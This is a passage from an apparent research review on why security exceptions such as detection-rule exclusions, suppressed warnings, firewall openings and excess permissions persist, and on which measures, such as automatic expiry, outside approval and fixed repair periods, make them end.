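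The program found 1,642 additions and 304 withdrawals, or 5.4 additions for every withdrawal. Maintainers changed the exclusions of 559 rules; 481 ended up with more exclusions than they started with, and 37 with fewer. The net number of exclusions per rule also rose, from under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, so the growth of the collection doesn't explain the increase.

To check the program, one author judged 120 changes by hand, without seeing the maintainers' explanations, and could not decide on 27 of them. The program had called 58 of the decided cases new exclusions, and 48 of those (83%) were.

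The estimate that the program catches 91% of new exclusions is less reliable. The program classified 5,861 changes as leaving the exclusions unchanged. The author reached a verdict on only 13 of these and found no mistakes, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 21%, which would mean more than 1,200 missed exclusions.

The ratio of additions to withdrawals is probably more reliable than either count, though the counting program's known errors make the ratio too low. For instance, if a maintainer replaces two named programs with the folder that contains them, the counting program records a withdrawal even though the rule now ignores more.

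### How long exclusions last

The ratio doesn't show how long an exclusion stays in force. Averaging the lifetimes of withdrawn exclusions would be misleading, because it leaves out every exclusion still in force. According to Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, Long and Evans found that when maintainers reversed a change, they restored the rule after a median of 114.5 hours. That figure covers only the changes that maintainers reversed, so it doesn't show that they generally fix their mistakes within a week.

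A survival curve avoids this problem. It shows the share of exclusions still in force at each age, and includes each exclusion for as long as it has been observed. Suppose a team adds 100 exclusions and removes 10 within a year, so 90% survive their first year. Of the remaining 90, 40 are too new to have completed a second year. The team removes two of the other 50 during their second year, so 96% of those survive it. The estimated share that survives both years is 90% of 96%, or about 86%.

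Dhananjeyan and Kumaran could follow 1,584 exclusions, of which maintainers had removed 203 by April 2026. An estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. The typical exclusion was followed for about three and a half years, so this estimate doesn't depend on guessing what will happen to new ones.

If the removal rate *r* were constant, the share surviving three years would be e^(−3*r*). A share of 0.867 implies a removal rate of about 4.8% a year. By the *a*/*r* formula, the number of exclusions would then level off at about 21 years' worth of additions.

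The rate is far from constant, though, as the study's survival figures show when converted to yearly rates.

| Age of exclusion | Share still in force at the end of the period | Removal rate, per year |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 96.6% | 42% |
| Rest of the first six months | 93.3% | 8% |
| Second six months | 89.9% | 7% |
| Second and third years | 86.7% | 1.8% |

If removals continued at 1.8% a year, the collection would level off at about 50 years' worth of additions, but it would keep growing if removals stopped. The estimate of 21 years is therefore probably too low.

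The age of the exclusions may explain less of the drop than it seems to. Maintainers made 58% of the additions between October 2021 and January 2023, and Long and Evans found that changes to what the rules search for peaked around 2022 and then fell sharply. Most exclusions therefore reached their second and third years when maintainers were making fewer such changes in general. Comparing exclusions of the same age from different years would help separate the two explanations.

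The program also makes errors in identifying removals. It checks whether a rule's exclusion counts have returned to their earlier level, so it can count the removal of one exclusion as the removal of another. This makes exclusions seem shorter-lived than they are. The program looks for removals in later revisions of the same rule, so it may also treat exclusions on deleted rules as still in force, which would make them seem longer-lived. Long and Evans counted 283 deleted rules among 4,204.

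Even a genuine deletion doesn't always mean that the maintainer has changed their mind about an exclusion. Of the 27 exclusions the rule on disk snapshots has had, the maintainer has deleted three and replaced each with a differently written version of much the same thing.

### Do the riskiest exclusions go first?

Maintainers don't seem to remove exclusions sooner where the stakes are higher, on rules that are the only cover for an attack technique. They had removed 8 of the 71 exclusions on such rules (11%), compared with 175 of the 1,268 on rules for techniques with other coverage (14%). If exclusions in both groups lasted equally long, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time (*p* = 0.49).

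With only eight removals, the first group's true share could be between about 6% and 21%, so maintainers may be considerably more or less careful with these exclusions.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran put the share of file and folder exclusions that an ordinary program can satisfy by choosing the right filename at 64.1%. This may be somewhat too high, because they judged each entry separately and a rule can combine several. In the disk-snapshot rule, for example, many of the filenames count only if the program is also inside the Windows folder, where an ordinary program can't normally write. But 40% of the exclusions that require a protected location cover a whole folder or some other broad pattern, so an attacker who gets in has plenty of choice.

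The study didn't observe any attacks, so it can't show that these gaps have caused a breach.

### What a public collection can't show

SigmaHQ is only one collection, and it is unusual because its maintainers write rules for many organizations and hear about false alarms from networks they have never seen. A company can delete the exclusion for a backup program once it stops using the program, but SigmaHQ's maintainers can't safely do so because another company may still use it. Their exclusions could therefore last longer than a single company's would.

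An organization that copies the rules also copies their exclusions, including those for software it has never used. An exclusion can therefore be justified in the public collection but pointless for most of the organizations that apply it.

The study also does not record whether the reason for each exclusion still applies. The Defender exclusion, for example, serves a purpose as long as Defender recreates its tasks during upgrades. The 86.7% figure is therefore strong evidence that exclusions in this collection last and accumulate, but it doesn't measure how many remain after their reasons have lapsed.

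### Suppressed warnings that hide nothing

Static analysers make it easier to test whether the reason for an exception still exists. These tools read code without running it and warn about possible faults. A developer who doesn't want to act on a warning can suppress it by adding a comment to the code. Researchers can later rerun the analyser to check whether the comment still hides a warning.

In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted warning suppressions in ten popular Python projects that use the analyser Pylint. Of the 1,873 suppressions in the latest versions, 952 (50.8%) hid no warning at all. For example, a developer might have suppressed a warning about a name that broke the naming rules, then later corrected the name without deleting the suppression comment.

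Pylint's developers renamed a warning about code that catches errors too broadly, and 99 of the useless suppressions still used the old name. These comments no longer hide the warning, but the code may still have the fault, so they are not evidence that the reason for the suppression has gone. Leaving them out reduces the useless share to 46%. The share ranged from 3 of 104 suppressions in one project to 136 of 138 in another, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team.

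Even so, this is better evidence than anything in the SigmaHQ study that exceptions remain after the reasons for them are gone. It doesn't depend on age or on anyone remembering why a developer added the comment.

A suppression that hides no warnings is harmless for the moment, but it can start hiding them later. Hu and colleagues examined 1,537 suppression histories and found 59 suppressions that later hid additional warnings, probably without the developers intending it. Six of the 59 had previously hidden no warnings. One comment at the top of a file originally hid three warnings and later hid 56 more, all about a different part of the code. In 36 of the 59 cases, the person whose edit led to the new hidden warnings had not added the suppression.

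As with SigmaHQ's exclusions, developers usually removed suppressions early or left them for years. In August 2023, one project still had suppressions from April 2015. The number of suppressions generally rose over time, with occasional sharp drops. In one project it fell from 530 to 230 in a single change because developers deleted 199 files, so the drop is weak evidence of careful review.

In a sample of 23 changes that removed suppressions, nine did so only as part of a larger edit. Another eight removed suppressions that had become useless, and five followed a repair of the original fault. Every useless suppression in the sample was already useless before the change that removed it, so developers could have deleted it earlier.

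### Why developers suppress warnings

Some suppressions are supposed to last. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) examined samples of suppressions from Java projects that used the analysers FindBugs or SpotBugs. Developers can write these suppressions in the code or in a separate configuration file.

| Reason for suppression | In configuration files | In the code |
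|---|---|---|
| The analyser was simply wrong | 5% | 4% |
| The warning was correct, but the developer left the fault in place | 27% | 34% |
| The warning matched its definition, but the code didn't need changing | 68% | 61% |

The last group includes test code, automatically generated files, and warnings based on assumptions that didn't hold for the project. A developer has no reason to remove such a suppression unless the code or the analyser changes, so its age doesn't indicate neglect.

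The suppressions of correct warnings are more like temporary exceptions. Most of those in the code were for faults that would have been easy to fix. Developers may have meant to come back to them, but Liargkovas and colleagues examined each project on only one date, so they could not measure how long the faults remained.

Hu and colleagues put the share of false alarms much higher, at 34%. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, because Liargkovas and colleagues had a separate category for warnings based on wrong assumptions. That category covered 40% of the suppressions in configuration files and 34% of those in the code.

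Most suppressed warnings also matter less than a security exception. Hu and colleagues counted 7,357 suppressions in a wider set of 46 Python projects, and only 39 were for security vulnerabilities. Developers might be more careful about removing those, but 39 is too few to tell.

Software can find useless suppressions automatically, although developers may not know this. Pylint has a check for them, but users have to turn it on, according to its documentation page *useless-suppression / I0021*. Cobbs (2025) proposed a similar warning for Java's compiler in *RFR*, a code review request. A firewall exception is harder to test this way, because a port with no traffic this month may still be essential for an annual report.

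### Firewall rules

Firewall histories are a closer match for the launch team's open port. In *The Evolution of Network Configuration*, Kim, Benson and colleagues (2011) studied five years of saved configurations from two American universities.

| University | Firewall lines added | Firewall lines deleted | Added per line deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech | 249,595 | 118,571 | 2.1 |
| Wisconsin | 193,499 | 73,827 | 2.6 |

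Most of these lines controlled which traffic could pass, but not all of them were exceptions. A line can block traffic as well as allow it, and one exception may need several lines. Wisconsin also installed about 260 firewalls during the period, each of which needed its own rules.

The deletions are also hard to interpret. In 2007 Georgia Tech's staff moved many access rules to new firewalls and deleted the old copies several days later. Kim and colleagues would have counted each line of those rules as both an addition and a deletion, although the university still allowed the same traffic. The ratios therefore show that configurations grew, but not how often exceptions were removed.

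Older research suggests why that growth matters. In *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, Wool (2010) found that more complex firewall rule sets tended to contain more errors, and that newer firewall software didn't seem to help. The finding about complexity confirmed one from Wool's 2004 study, which appears to have been the first quantitative study of real firewall rules. The 2004 sample came from organizations that had paid for an outside audit, perhaps because they already suspected a problem.

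Forgotten exceptions make a set of rules longer and probably harder to understand. But complex networks also need complicated rules, so the correlation between rule complexity and errors doesn't show that deleting old exceptions would prevent errors.

### Unused cloud permissions

More recent research has looked at cloud permissions, which control what a program may do with stored data and other services. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) analysed the public code of 789 applications that run on Amazon's cloud. They worked out which permissions each application needed and compared them with those its developers had granted.

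Of the applications studied, 47.7% had more permissions than they needed. The median number granted was nine, and the median number needed was one. In one task-management application, five functions shared the same six permissions, although each used only one. The function that listed tasks could also delete them, so an attacker who took it over could do much more damage than if it had only the permission it used.

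Some of the excess permissions were dangerous. In 18.8% of the applications, they included ones that could help an attacker gain wider access.

An unused permission may have been unnecessary from the start, rather than left over from an earlier need. Developers often grant a whole group of permissions at once because that is quicker than working out which ones a program requires. In 23.3% of the applications, they had used a wildcard, a pattern that covers many permissions. One common wildcard grants all 106 actions on Amazon's file storage service, most of which the program may never have needed.

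Yeboah-Duako and Datta collected the applications over three days in October 2025, so they could not tell which permissions had once been necessary. They also inferred which permissions each application needed without running it. They tried to allow for permissions that the code uses indirectly, but may have misclassified some. Their results are good evidence that access is often too broad, but weak evidence about how long unnecessary access lasts.

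### Approved exceptions with end dates

Hardly any of the entries in these studies had an end date or a formal approver. The 4.8% removal rate is therefore a poor basis for forecasting the number of approved exceptions in a company where each one expires after six months unless somebody files a new request. The recurring expiry dates make someone at that company act, and SigmaHQ has nothing similar.

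Formal exceptions also take more effort to obtain. A SigmaHQ maintainer can add an exclusion with one line, while an employee may wait weeks for a security office's decision. That effort could discourage trivial requests, leaving exceptions with stronger and longer-lasting reasons. It could also make teams reluctant to give up an exception they might need again. Either effect would tend to make formal exceptions last longer, while their end dates tend to shorten them.

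The results apply more directly to the technical change that an exception permits. Illinois State University's system opens a ticket when an exemption expires, but if nobody acts on the ticket, the firewall rule stays in place, much like an old exclusion in SigmaHQ.

Suppose a company grants 40 firewall exceptions a year and removes each one from its register after 12 months without renewing it. The register will never list more than 40. But if staff delete 4.8% of the matching firewall lines each year, the firewall will have about 320 openings after ten years, about 280 of them without a valid exception. An auditor who checked only the register would think the time limit was working.

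## Interviews and experiments with people who request and approve exceptions

Version histories show that exceptions stay in place but seldom show why. Someone may have feared an outage, forgotten that the exception existed, or reviewed it and decided to keep it. To find out which, researchers have interviewed people who manage access and asked others to make decisions in experiments. Most of this work concerns permissions in general, such as who may open a folder or a laboratory door, and only some of those permissions are exceptions to a rule. The decisions are similar, though, because someone has to grant the access and someone has to notice when it is no longer needed.

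### Granting more than the request

When a system wrongly refuses someone access to a file, an administrator has to find the setting responsible and change it. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) found that administrators often work by trial and error and end up allowing too much, partly because the system gives them little information about what went wrong. Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023) report in *Multiview* that these fixes introduced security faults in 38.1% of the cases. The cases came from online forums and mailing lists, where people ask about problems they couldn't solve themselves, so the share for routine requests is probably lower. Some of the advice on the forums is also bad, such as the top-voted answer to one Apache web server problem, which was to switch off the server's access control completely.

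Shen and colleagues gave 11 professionals and nine graduate students five real access problems to fix. For each problem, half the participants had a report from the researchers' software, which listed possible fixes and what else each one would allow. With the report, 2% of the fixes were insecure, compared with 44% without it. The 2% figure applies only to problems the software can diagnose, and in a wider test it diagnosed 89 out of 112.

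In one of the five problems, a student volunteer could not open this year's admissions applications. Four of the ten participants without the report added the volunteer to the admissions officers' group, whose members could also read financial records.

The participants had nothing to gain from granting too much access, and most of them probably failed to see a narrower fix. So people can create excessive access without a bad incentive. Incentives may better explain why that access lasts, since users complain when a system refuses them but rarely report that they can see too much. Excessive access also makes later review harder. When the admissions season ends, a reviewer may know that the volunteer no longer needs the applications, but the system will show only that the volunteer belongs to the officers' group.

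### Who remembers the exception

In *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009), Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 people who managed access to rooms or files at two universities and three non-profits. Some decided who should have access, while others programmed the locks and file systems. In this study, an exception is any departure from the organization's normal policy, such as giving an office key to someone who doesn't work in that office.

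None of the people who programmed the systems liked exceptions, and four tried to ban them. A network administrator whom the researchers call Ralf complained that exceptions were hard to manage and that it was hard even to remember they existed. Ralf's memory was the most complete documentation his organization had. If he left, the organization would lose the reasons for its exceptions and might no longer know it had any.

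The interviews only partly fit the idea that administrators leave exceptions alone for fear of causing an outage. The interviewees did worry about blame, and most of those who programmed the systems kept records to prove who had asked for each change. But they also found exceptions a nuisance, which gave them a reason to remove them. Ralf, one of the interviewees, tried to disable accounts as soon as he knew that their owners had left.

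Their bigger problem was learning about staff changes that should have altered someone's access. Six interviewees described times when nobody had told them about such a change. The people who knew who needed access usually couldn't see the settings and had to ask for a list. David, who managed the locks at one organization, sent out these lists every month. Two other interviewees, Beth and Sara, received monthly lists but reviewed them only once or twice a year, and occasionally found people who shouldn't have had access.

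David entered students and other temporary workers into the system with an end date, and it removed them automatically. He said this worked well, except that now and then a manager forgot to report a change of plan and someone lost access too early. Such mistakes are easy to discover because people complain when they are locked out, but nobody complains if they can still open the doors after their job has ended.

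David also refused to put exceptions into the lock system. Instead, the security guards kept a list of extra people they could let into particular rooms. The guards could at least see who was on it, but an auditor who examined only the locks would have found no exceptions. Other workarounds may be harder to find. *How users bypass access control*, a study of 118 people's experiences in a multinational company, argues that problems with access control often remain invisible to the people who make security decisions.

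Bauer and colleagues interviewed thirteen people, recruited through existing contacts, none of whom worked at a for-profit company. This sample is enough to show how an organization can lose track of an exception, but not how often that happens.

### Reviewing a long list

Many organizations try to catch forgotten access with periodic reviews, in which managers confirm or revoke each permission. *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014) found through interviews that reviewers made mistakes and struggled with the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of the reviews and unusual cases. The researchers designed a new interface and compared it with two commercial ones in a study of 340 participants. It made reviewing more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another. Jaferian's thesis,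 *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, reports 430 participants but the same gains.

In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten experts what percentage of permissions in medium-sized and large organizations were excessive, and the average answer was 22.8%. In *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*, Groll, Kern and colleagues (2021) studied a real case in which reviewers revoked 1.2%. If the experts' figure held there too, the reviewers removed at most about one in 19 of the excessive permissions. However, the experts were estimating, and seven of the ten advised on access systems or built them for a living.

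Making reviewers explain their decisions may not help much. One expert recalled that when a review required a note for each permission, one reviewer typed question marks into every box.

### Blame or habit

Reviewers face much the same lopsided risk as an administrator with an old firewall port. Baumer and colleagues add that a reviewer who wrongly revokes a permission takes the blame alone, but one who wrongly keeps it shares the blame with every earlier approver.

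Their experiment removed this risk, because the 102 students who took part faced no penalty for mistakes. The students received a description of an invented marketing department and were asked to review 160 of its permissions, half of which were unneeded. The review software preselected "keep" for one group and "revoke" for another, and left the choice blank for the third.

| Preselected answer | Permissions revoked | Unneeded ones revoked (of 80) | Needed ones revoked (of 80) | Average time |
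|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 60 | 8 | 26 minutes |
| Keep | 66 | 59 | 7 | 19 minutes |
| Revoke | 77 | 64 | 13 | 21 minutes |

A calculation from the study's averages for revocations and accuracy suggests that preselecting "revoke" led students to revoke about ten more permissions each, and that roughly half of these extra revocations mistakenly removed needed permissions. The study found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Baumer and colleagues write that the "revoke" group removed fewer unneeded permissions than the group with no preselection, but they base this on the share of unneeded permissions among those that students kept. One student in the "revoke" group revoked everything, so that share means little for that student.

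Students with no preselected answer still kept 58% of the permissions, when they should have kept 50%. Fear of blame can't explain this, because the students wouldn't be blamed for their choices. Baumer and colleagues suggest status quo bias, which would also explain why preselecting "keep" made almost no difference, since the students would already lean toward leaving permissions in place.

Despite their bias, the students revoked about 75% of the unneeded permissions, while the real reviewers may have revoked 5% or less, so habit alone is unlikely to explain the low figure. Real reviewers may also fear blame, lack information about what each permission is for, or face far more than 160 decisions. The experiment included none of these factors, so it can't show which matters most.

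Two of the four researchers worked for the company that makes the review software. However, the results only partly favored preselected answers, which saved time and reduced frustration but did not improve accuracy.

### How long to remember a decision

One large field experiment varied how long exceptions lasted, although it studied people using a web browser at their own risk. A browser shows a warning when it can't verify a website's identity. The cause is more often a badly configured site than an attacker, so browsers usually let people override the warning. The browser then stores that decision for some time, which makes it a small temporary exception that the same person requests and approves.

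Google's Chrome used to keep a user's decision to override a security warning only until the browser restarted. In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt (2016) randomly assigned Chrome users to six policies for how long to keep these decisions, and recorded 1,614,542 warnings. They measured how often people heeded a warning by not continuing to the site. They also measured "regret", or how often people who had overridden a warning heeded the same one after their exception expired.

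| How long Chrome remembered the decision | Warnings heeded | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Until restart | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| Three days | 67% | 17% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| One month | 74% | 26% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

Weinberger and Felt wanted to reduce false alarms because people who see the same pointless warning every day may learn to ignore all warnings. Similarly, if exceptions expire too often, a security office might start approving renewals without reading them.

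The rise from 56% to 75% could have happened without people becoming more careful. Under the shortest policy, users heeded 56 of every 100 warnings. If a longer policy only removed 25 repeat warnings that they would have overridden anyway, they would heed 56 of the remaining 75, which is about 75%.

The regret figures are more relevant to standing exceptions. When people saw the same warning again after a three-month exception expired, they reversed their earlier decision about a quarter of the time. With a permanent exception, they would all have reached the page without seeing the warning again. Regret is a rough measure because it also counts people who leave the page after a distraction.

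The other three-quarters of the decisions amounted to renewals. Fear of blame probably doesn't explain the renewals, since these people were deciding for themselves. Many were probably right to renew, because false alarms are much more common than attacks. A high renewal rate is therefore weak evidence of neglect.

Chrome adopted the one-week policy in September 2015. Weinberger and Felt had decided to accept at most five percentage points more regret than under the old policy, and within that limit, users heeded the largest share of warnings under the one-week policy. They acknowledge that another company could weigh regret against heeded warnings differently.

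Firefox made such exceptions permanent unless the user chose otherwise, which users did 21% of the time. Some of the rest may have wanted a permanent exception, but others may never have thought about the choice. In Weinberger and Felt's survey about Chrome, 49% of Australian respondents and 60% of American respondents said they didn't know how long the browser would remember their decision.

### The missing comparison

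None of these studies compares, inside an organization, exceptions that lapse unless someone renews them with exceptions that continue unless someone ends them. All of the Chrome exceptions in the experiment lapsed, but at different times. The students' review comes closest, but each student had to go through the list and submit an answer, whereas a firewall exception that lapses by default ends even if nobody reviews it. The department was also fictional, so students who revoked a permission it needed didn't have to deal with an angry colleague.

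A company could fill this gap by randomly choosing which existing exceptions lapse and which continue. A year later, it would count the exceptions still in force in each group, along with the outages and repeat requests. Someone would also need to check which exceptions still had a valid reason, because the counts alone wouldn't show which removals were useful and which were mistakes. If half of the extra removals were mistakes, as they seem to have been among the students, the company would have to decide how many outages it would accept for each forgotten exception it closed.

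## Which measures make exceptions end

Without such a trial, the best evidence comes from fields that already enforce limits on exceptions, such as web security, aviation and the submarine service. Their methods address different reasons why exceptions last, so an organization needs to know why its own last before choosing a method.

### Automatic expiry

If a firewall automatically closes a port on the exception's end date, anyone who still needs the port has to ask for it again. This works even when nobody is responsible for removing exceptions, whereas an end date recorded in a register needs someone to act on it.

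Some companies grant administrator access for only a few hours. An engineer requests access to a server, a colleague or a program approves the request, and the system withdraws the access when the time runs out. Approval can easily become routine, but the time limit still helps. An engineer who gets four hours of access every working day has it for 20 of the week's 168 hours, so a thief with the engineer's password has 88% less time to use it on that server. The benefit disappears if the thief can also request access and a program approves it.

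The Chrome experiment is the best evidence that expiry ends exceptions people no longer want. About a quarter of users turned back after a three-month exception expired.

Payment companies had a harder time with expiry in 2016, because it could cost them money. A certificate is a digital document used to verify a server's identity. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and devices that check the expiry date won't connect after it has passed. Many certificates relied on a method called SHA-1, which had become so weak that an attacker might be able to forge a certificate. The industry therefore banned new SHA-1 certificates from the start of 2016.

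The payment processor Worldpay missed that deadline through an oversight. *Proposed limited exception to SHA-1 issuance* (Markham, 2016) reports that Worldpay needed nine more SHA-1 certificates within days, or over 10,000 payment terminals would stop working. Markham, who worked for Firefox's maker, Mozilla, proposed limiting each certificate to 90 days. Under this proposal, Worldpay could get replacements, but Mozilla might tighten the terms. Mozilla then agreed to a conditional exception.

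A Mozilla colleague, Richard Barnes, acknowledged in the same discussion that the short limit could add to the danger. An attacker's opportunity comes when an authority signs a certificate, and replacing nine certificates every 90 days until the end of the year would mean signing 36. Short limits therefore make more sense for an open port, which is dangerous for as long as it stays open. Barnes still supported the limit because it gave Worldpay a reason to upgrade quickly.

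Another processor, First Data, told its customers to upgrade by the end of June and later set a second deadline. *SHA-1 exception First Data* (Lamb, 2016) reports that 300,000 customers, or 25%, missed both deadlines. First Data then asked for certificates that would last into 2017.

It also had a plan to find the remaining outdated terminals, described in *SHA-1 exception request* (Coclin, 2016). From 18 October, it would repeatedly switch its network to the newer method for short periods, so that outdated terminals would briefly fail and merchants would call their suppliers. An administrator could similarly test an old firewall port by blocking it for ten minutes and seeing who complains, although this would miss a program that uses the port once a year.

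Mozilla granted the exception only until 31 December. Markham (2016), in *SHA-1 exception request*, said one reason was fairness to other companies, many of which had worked hard to upgrade on time. Coclin, who represented Symantec, First Data's certificate authority, conceded that two of the four browser makers would not accept a later date. In mid-December First Data (2016) warned that about 10% of merchants on the affected platforms would be unable to process payments once the certificates expired.

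That warning came before the deadline, so it doesn't show how many terminals failed. The two percentages may also count different things. If they are roughly comparable, more than half of the stragglers upgraded in about ten weeks, after missing two deadlines that First Data had set itself. The short bursts may have helped, but so may an end date that First Data couldn't move.

### Public decisions and refusal

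Browser makers could refuse a later date because each browser has a list of the certificate authorities it trusts. An authority removed from that list can no longer sell certificates that work on ordinary websites.

Several people in the Worldpay discussion wanted Mozilla to use that power. Andrew Ayer argued that an exception would teach other companies not to take deadlines seriously. Eric Mill thought Worldpay should buy its affected customers new terminals. SecurityWeek reported that after Mozilla agreed to the exception, Brian Smith, a former Mozilla employee, said publicly that Mozilla had made it profitable to defy its policies.

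At least two more payment processors, TSYS and First Data, received exceptions later that year. This fits Ayer's prediction, but Mozilla had already understood in February that processors other than Worldpay were in difficulty, so they might have asked for exceptions anyway.

In June, Google's Whalley suggested a formal process to replace improvised decisions (Whalley, 2016, *Proposal of a SHA-1 exception procedure*). Symantec wanted to give some details only to the browser makers, but Sleevi, also at Google, rejected this because private decisions would invite "compromise, coercion, or negligence" (Sleevi, 2016, *Proposal of a SHA-1 exception procedure*). The process allowed at least ten days for questions, and Whalley approved the TSYS request on the tenth day (Whalley, 2016, *SHA-1 exception application status*).

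A public request preserves the reason for an exception even if everyone involved changes jobs. It also lets outsiders notice a pattern, as Lamb did with First Data's missed deadlines. But a company can't safely publish a list of its open firewall ports, because attackers would read it. Showing the list to its own staff would bring some of the same benefits.

Browser makers have been stricter about faulty certificates. A certificate authority that issues one must revoke it within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault, according to Mozilla's *CA/Responding To An Incident*. If a customer hasn't installed a replacement by then, visitors may be unable to reach the customer's website, so authorities come under pressure to delay revocation.

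Wilson (2024), in *Proposal for an Interim Policy to Address Delayed Revocation*, suggested allowing delays only if a customer explicitly requested one and met set conditions. Mozilla's current policy is tougher and allows no exceptions to the revocation deadlines. Auditors must list every delay in the certificate authority's next audit statement, and repeated delays without good reason can lead to the authority's removal from Firefox's list of trusted authorities.

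The threat is credible because Google has carried out a similar one. In June 2024, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates in November from Entrust, one of the oldest certificate authorities. Google blamed six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. It did not specifically mention late revocations. Sectigo's *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates* (2024) did, but Sectigo was competing for Entrust's customers.

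Six years is a long time to wait for a penalty, but browser makers have good reason to hesitate, because removing a certificate authority forces all its customers to find another. Google reduced the disruption by continuing to trust certificates that Entrust had issued before the cutoff.

Refusing exceptions doesn't stop delays. The Chinese certificate authority SHECA had to revoke a group of certificates by 13 October 2025 but postponed this until 21 October (wangjiatai, 2025, *SHECA*). In an earlier case, Chrome's staff told the certificate authority involved that they had no power to grant an exception and that it had to weigh the risks of a delay itself (*DigiCert*). If it chose to delay, it had to file a public report.

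Approving a delay does not make a faulty certificate less dangerous while the delay lasts. But SHECA's delay was public and had an end date eight days away, while the IRS could not show that much for most of its outdated software.

### Approval from outside the project

A manager with a launch date to meet has a reason to approve an extension. In the US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, managers can't do so alone. The Navy started the program in 1963, two months after losing the submarine USS Thresher. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) says that a program manager who wants to adjust a requirement needs approval from two other organizations, one with final authority over technical requirements and one that verifies that submarines comply with them.

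The board contrasted this with NASA, where the shuttle program controlled both engineering and safety. Programs bought safety services from NASA's centers, so the people checking a program depended on it for their funding. One official worked for the Houston center, the shuttle program and headquarters at once, and had to independently assess activities that included the official's own.

After the Challenger accident, the Presidential Commission recommended that NASA set up an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office within months, but its head lacked that authority, and safety staff still relied on other programs for money. GAO criticized the funding arrangement in 1990, but it was still in place when Columbia was lost.

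The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the submarine program granted few waivers, but gave no count. Unlike some of the shuttle's requirements, the submarine program's were also achievable, which would keep the number of waivers low no matter who approved them.

Some of the board's other figures are impressive but hard to interpret. The Navy had run nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, but that was a separate program with a similar division of authority. Rockets that the Aerospace Corporation independently checked for the Air Force had a 2.9% failure rate, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

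Expired certifications in the Navy's surface fleet fell sharply after the Navy began requiring high-level approval for waivers, but it also gave crews more time and help to train.

Independence helps little if the approver can't realistically refuse. FedRAMP was independent of Microsoft, yet it authorized GCC High partly because other agencies already depended on the service. Even with an outside approver, each exception needs an end date to prompt a review, or it may never be reviewed after the first approval.

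### Fixed repair periods

Airlines regularly fly aircraft with broken equipment, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows for items on an approved minimum equipment list. Each airline bases its list on a master list for the aircraft type and can make it stricter but not looser. Any other equipment that affects airworthiness has to work before takeoff.

The list also gives the conditions for flying without each item. An aircraft with a broken landing light, for instance, might be allowed to fly only by day. The time allowed for repair depends on the item's category (FAA, *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL*, 2023).

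| Category | Time allowed for repair | Extension the airline can approve itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item | None |
| B | 3 days | One, of up to 3 days |
| C | 10 days | One, of up to 10 days |
| D | 120 days | None |

The count starts the day after someone records the fault. If a mechanic logs a category B fault on 26 January, the airline has until the end of 29 January to repair it. After that, the aircraft can't fly unless the airline approves an extension itself. It must then tell the FAA within 24 hours, and the FAA can withdraw the privilege if the airline abuses it. Any further extension needs the FAA's agreement, as does any extension for categories A and D.

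Because the FAA and the airline settle these limits in advance, nobody has to negotiate a repair date while passengers wait to board. The limits also counter the capability trap. An aircraft on the ground earns nothing, so the airline has a reason to keep spare parts and set aside time for repairs.

CMS and the IRS also set repair deadlines, but a computer with an overdue flaw usually keeps running. The NRC set no general limit for fire watches. A company could copy the airlines by disconnecting a laptop that has been missing a critical update for three days. Disconnecting its only payroll server would be much harder, whereas an airline can often use another aircraft.

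People can also get around a fixed period simply by marking a fault as repaired and logging it again the next day to restart the clock. The FAA wants supervisors to review every postponed repair and the reason for any delay, which should make this harder. Its guidance is evidence that the system was designed carefully, but it contains no figures on how often airlines meet their deadlines, so it doesn't show how well the system works.

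### Changing the rule or the tool

Minimum equipment lists began when the FAA recognized that some flights are safe without every instrument working. Airlines can still ask to add items to a master list, but they have to explain how losing the item would affect the flight, what the next most serious failure would be, and how much extra work the crew would have.

Security rules can also allow alternatives. In its cybersecurity rules, the U.S. Coast Guard distinguishes a waiver from an "equivalency", in which an operator meets the purpose of a requirement by a different but equally effective method. If many operators use the same alternative, the Coast Guard could add it to the rule so that they no longer have to apply to use it.

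Individual teams rarely have a reason to push for such a change. Suppose sixty teams renew the same exception twice a year, and each renewal takes the team two hours and a reviewer three. The renewals take 600 hours a year in total. If an engineer could fix the underlying tool in 400 hours, the fix would save that much time in eight months, but each team would save only four hours a year.

Certificates are revoked late partly because customers who replace them by hand need more time. Mozilla now requires a certificate authority to support automatic issuance if it wants to add a new website root to Firefox's list. The industry's standards body, the CA/Browser Forum (2025), proposed that authorities prepare plans for mass revocations and test them every year. A certificate authority quoted in *MRSP 3.0* objected to an earlier idea of revoking randomly chosen customer certificates as a test,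 because its contracts didn't provide for that.

A rule change can also hide a problem, as it did when workers at the Waterford nuclear plant redefined a continuous fire watch. The FAA's policy on short extensions to maintenance intervals, *N 8900.541*, guards against something similar by barring an airline from repeating extensions so often that they amount to a longer interval for its whole fleet. An airline that wants a longer interval should have to show directly that it is safe.

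### Do strict limits create workarounds?

The main objection to these limits is that people who can't get an exception will break the rule anyway. Some do break rules without permission, as the nuclear plants did when they relied on manual actions without exemptions.

Hidden exceptions can be worse than approved ones because they may lack a compensating control. Suppose a company has 100 equally risky exceptions, each with a control that removes 80% of the risk, and halves its register by refusing to renew 50 of them. If ten of the refused teams secretly continue without the control, the company's total risk is the same as before. If twenty do, it is 50% higher.

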